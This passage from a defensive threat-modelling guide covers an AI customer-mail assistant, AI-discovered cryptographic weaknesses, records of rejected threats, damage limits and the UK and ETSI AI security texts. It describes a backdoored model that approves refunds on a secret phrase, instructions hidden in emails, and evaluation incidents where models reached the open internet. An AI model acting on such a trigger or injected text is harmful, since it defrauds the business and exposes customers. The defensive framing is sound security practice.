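Customers and staff can also cause harm without meaning to. Microsoft describes people who overestimate what a system knows, use it for something its designers never intended, or accept mistakes that are hard to spot. A customer might ask the assistant whether an old heater is safe to leave on overnight and trust the answer as if it came from an expert.

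### Ratings that go out of date

Many threat models assume that a stranger who copies an encrypted message cannot read it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish their critical systems earlier. The companies are not publishing their methods, and the statement does not name the algorithms.

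The retailer therefore cannot tell whether its staff login or its connection to the model supplier uses any of the affected cryptography. Rating "a stranger reads our encrypted traffic" as highly feasible would be premature. It would be more useful to list the places where the retailer relies on encryption and ask its suppliers when they will switch. Data that must stay secret for many years should come first, because somebody can copy it now and keep it until they can decrypt it.

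A longer list of threats would not have made much difference here. The retailer could hardly have found the weaknesses itself, and the entry "somebody breaks the encryption" would probably have led to no action in 2025. Setting the threat aside was reasonable at the time, but if nobody wrote down the assumption that the encryption would hold, the team has to work out from memory which of its decisions depended on it.

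AI had already shown signs of becoming good at this kind of work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The paper gave a retailer reason to ask how quickly its suppliers could change their encryption, but not to replace anything.

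Attacks also become more feasible when they take less time and skill. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others. The signatories warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because AI was putting sophisticated methods within reach of more people. The letter is a forecast, and some of the signatories sell AI or security services, but the effect on a rating could be large. On the ISO points scale, an attack that needs up to six months and several experts, and nothing else that scores points, totals 25 and rates very low. If AI tools let one proficient person do it within a month, the total drops to 7 and the rating rises to high. Because ratings can change in this way, each one should have a date.

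### Records of rejected threats

When the team sets a threat aside, it should write down why, in more detail than "unlikely", so that somebody could later show the reason to be wrong. Here are two sample records the team might have written for the mailbox assistant in March 2026.

| | Poisoned base model | Broken encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The supplier's model approves refunds whenever an email contains a secret phrase | A stranger copies the traffic between the retailer and the supplier and reads customers' emails |
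| Worst outcome | Repeated false refunds | Customers' addresses and complaints become public |
| Why we set it aside | Very low feasibility: the attacker must get past the supplier's data filters and wait months for a new model | Nobody has reported a practical way to break the encryption we use |
| Assumptions | We do not fine-tune on customer emails; nobody has shown a backdoor that makes a commercial model misuse a tool | The encryption holds; every connection to the supplier uses it |
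| What limits the damage anyway | Refunds go only to the original card; the tool handler stops at a daily total | We send the supplier only the details the model needs |
| How we test this | Try to exceed the daily total; ask the supplier for its test results | Check the connection settings every three months |
| Reopen if | We start fine-tuning; the supplier replaces the model; somebody demonstrates such a backdoor | A government agency or major technology company reports a weakness in encryption now in use |
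| Owner and next review | Data scientist, March 2027 | Security analyst, March 2027 |

The analyst would reopen the second record in response to the joint statement of 5 December, but not the July results, because those did not affect encryption in use. The analyst might leave the rating alone for now, since the statement describes no immediate threat, and open a ticket to ask the supplier and the payment company for the date of the switch.

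A reopening condition should be an event that a particular person would hear about. "If the threat becomes more serious" is too vague to watch for. The data scientist will know if the retailer starts fine-tuning, but may not know that the supplier has replaced the model unless the contract requires notice. The team also has to keep the number of conditions small, because people will soon stop checking 30 different ones. If 30 records share five or six conditions, one person can check them all in a few minutes when something changes.

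Writing a full record for every rejected threat would recreate the work the team hoped to avoid. The team can write full records only for threats that could lead to an intolerable outcome and a single sentence for each of the others. The records describe what the retailer has chosen not to defend against, so they should not be open to everyone in the company.

### Limits on damage, and tests of assumptions

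Some defences work even when the team has misjudged the cause. Microsoft calls this limiting the "blast radius", and treats some remaining risk as normal in systems whose outputs vary. For refunds, the tool handler could stop after paying out $2,000 in a day and wait for an employee. The retailer could then lose at most $2,000 before somebody looked, or $6,000 if nobody looked between Friday morning and Monday morning. The same limit would apply whether the cause was a fraudster, a poisoned model or a programming error.

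With the limit in place, an attacker who wanted to annoy the retailer could use up the daily total by mid-morning and make honest customers wait. A limit on quantity also does little to protect secrets, because one leaked address may be enough. It is better to keep addresses away from the assistant altogether. Most refund requests need only an order number and a price, so the lookup could leave the address out.

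The retailer also has to notice when something is wrong. Microsoft recommends logging which input led to each action and planning responses in advance, such as switching off a feature. If the retailer had an alert for refunds reaching twice their usual level by noon and a switch to disable the refund tool, a support employee could act without waiting for an engineer. The police complaint about the false tip shows that slow detection can damage an organisation's reputation even when the incident itself does little harm.

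Assumptions need their own tests. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the error in seconds.

The retailer's engineers can run equally simple checks, such as asking the assistant about another customer's order, trying to sign in to the staff website without the code from a phone, and sending an email that names a different reply address. They should start with the assumptions that the most records depend on, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the settings change. The retailer can't confirm some assumptions by testing, such as that a rented model has no backdoor, so the record for the backdoor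 threat relies heavily on the limit on refunds.

### When to stop

A team should agree on a stopping rule before the session, or it will stop when people get tired. The retailer's team could stop looking for threats once it has met three conditions:

- it has worked back from each intolerable outcome to the places where customers, staff and suppliers can affect the system;
- every threat it has written down has either a ticket or a record;
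- the last 15 minutes have produced no threat that needs a new defence.

The last condition keeps the group from listing endless variations. A twelfth way to hide instructions in an email is a new threat, but if the restriction on recipients already deals with it, the group does not need to extend the session for it. If time runs out first, the scribe notes which outcomes the group did not reach, and the next session begins there.

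A rough calculation can show how much a team may have missed. Two groups look for threats separately. If they find a and b real threats, with c in common, the total number is roughly

N ≈ a × b ÷ c.

The two teams at the vehicle manufacturer found 12 and 13 correct threats, six of them in common. The method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake suggests a total of 26 from these figures. Together the teams had found 19, so perhaps seven were missing.

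The estimate assumes that every threat is equally easy to find and that the groups work independently. If some threats are obvious, both groups find them and the estimate is too low. If the groups use methods that lead them to different parts of the system, as those two teams did, the estimate may be too high. Either way, a small overlap is a good reason to hold another session.

### What the official texts require

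Principle 3 of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers threat modelling. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference affects how often a team has to repeat its threat modelling.

Under the Code, developers and system operators, the organisations that build AI systems and those that run them, *shall* analyse threats and manage the risks. They *shall* also carry out threat modelling to address any risk that arises when somebody adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the system's life. Threat modelling *should* include regular reviews. So raising the refund limit from $200 to $300 would require the retailer to look at the threats again, while an annual review with no change to the system would only be good practice.

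Threat modelling should also cover attacks specific to AI. The Code's examples are data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). The list is not exhaustive, so the retailer can also include prompt injection, which the Code mentions in its introduction but not in this provision. Prompt injection matters more to the retailer than the three listed attacks because it rents its model.

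Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes how the UK Code became the basis for a technical specification and then for a formal European standard, EN 304 223. The European standards body ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the Code's provisions on threat modelling almost word for word. Hall expects organisations to refer to the standard in supplier requirements and procurement, so a retailer that never chose to follow it may still find it in a contract.

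Neither text asks for a complete list of threats, and Principle 3 has no rule for when to stop looking for them. The "comprehensive inventory" that ETSI requires covers assets and the connections between them. Operators can leave some risks in place because they choose controls based on cost and their own tolerance for risk. Both texts accept that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after an organisation has applied its controls.

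It does, however, require developers who identify a threat they cannot resolve to tell the operators, who must then tell the users. Prompt injection is an obvious candidate. The retailer would presumably have to warn its customers. The texts recommend that such warnings describe the risk in detail, but a fraudster could read them too. The retailer could tell customers that an AI system writes the replies, that it can make mistakes or be misled, and that they should telephone about anything dangerous, but not explain how to mislead it.

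Sotiropoulos's guide to the Code goes further, recommending that teams record each threat's likelihood, severity and mitigations, with the mitigations taken from OWASP's or MITRE's standard lists. It defines "regularly" according to risk, from continuous or daily action for high-risk systems to quarterly or yearly action for lower-risk ones. In a scenario covering chatbots that run on a rented model, including a small retailer's, it advises the team to consider functions that the model has but the product does not use. If the supplier's model also accepts sound recordings, for instance, the retailer should either block them or work out what someone could do with them.

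The guide comes closest to asking for completeness outside Principle 3, in its advice on permissions, which says an assessment should cover "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones". Nobody could list every state of a language model, but Sotiropoulos also suggests listing every system the AI can reach and its permissions on each, then asking a security specialist what harm the AI could do with them. The mailbox assistant has four tools, so the specialist could go through all of them in an afternoon without predicting what the model will write.
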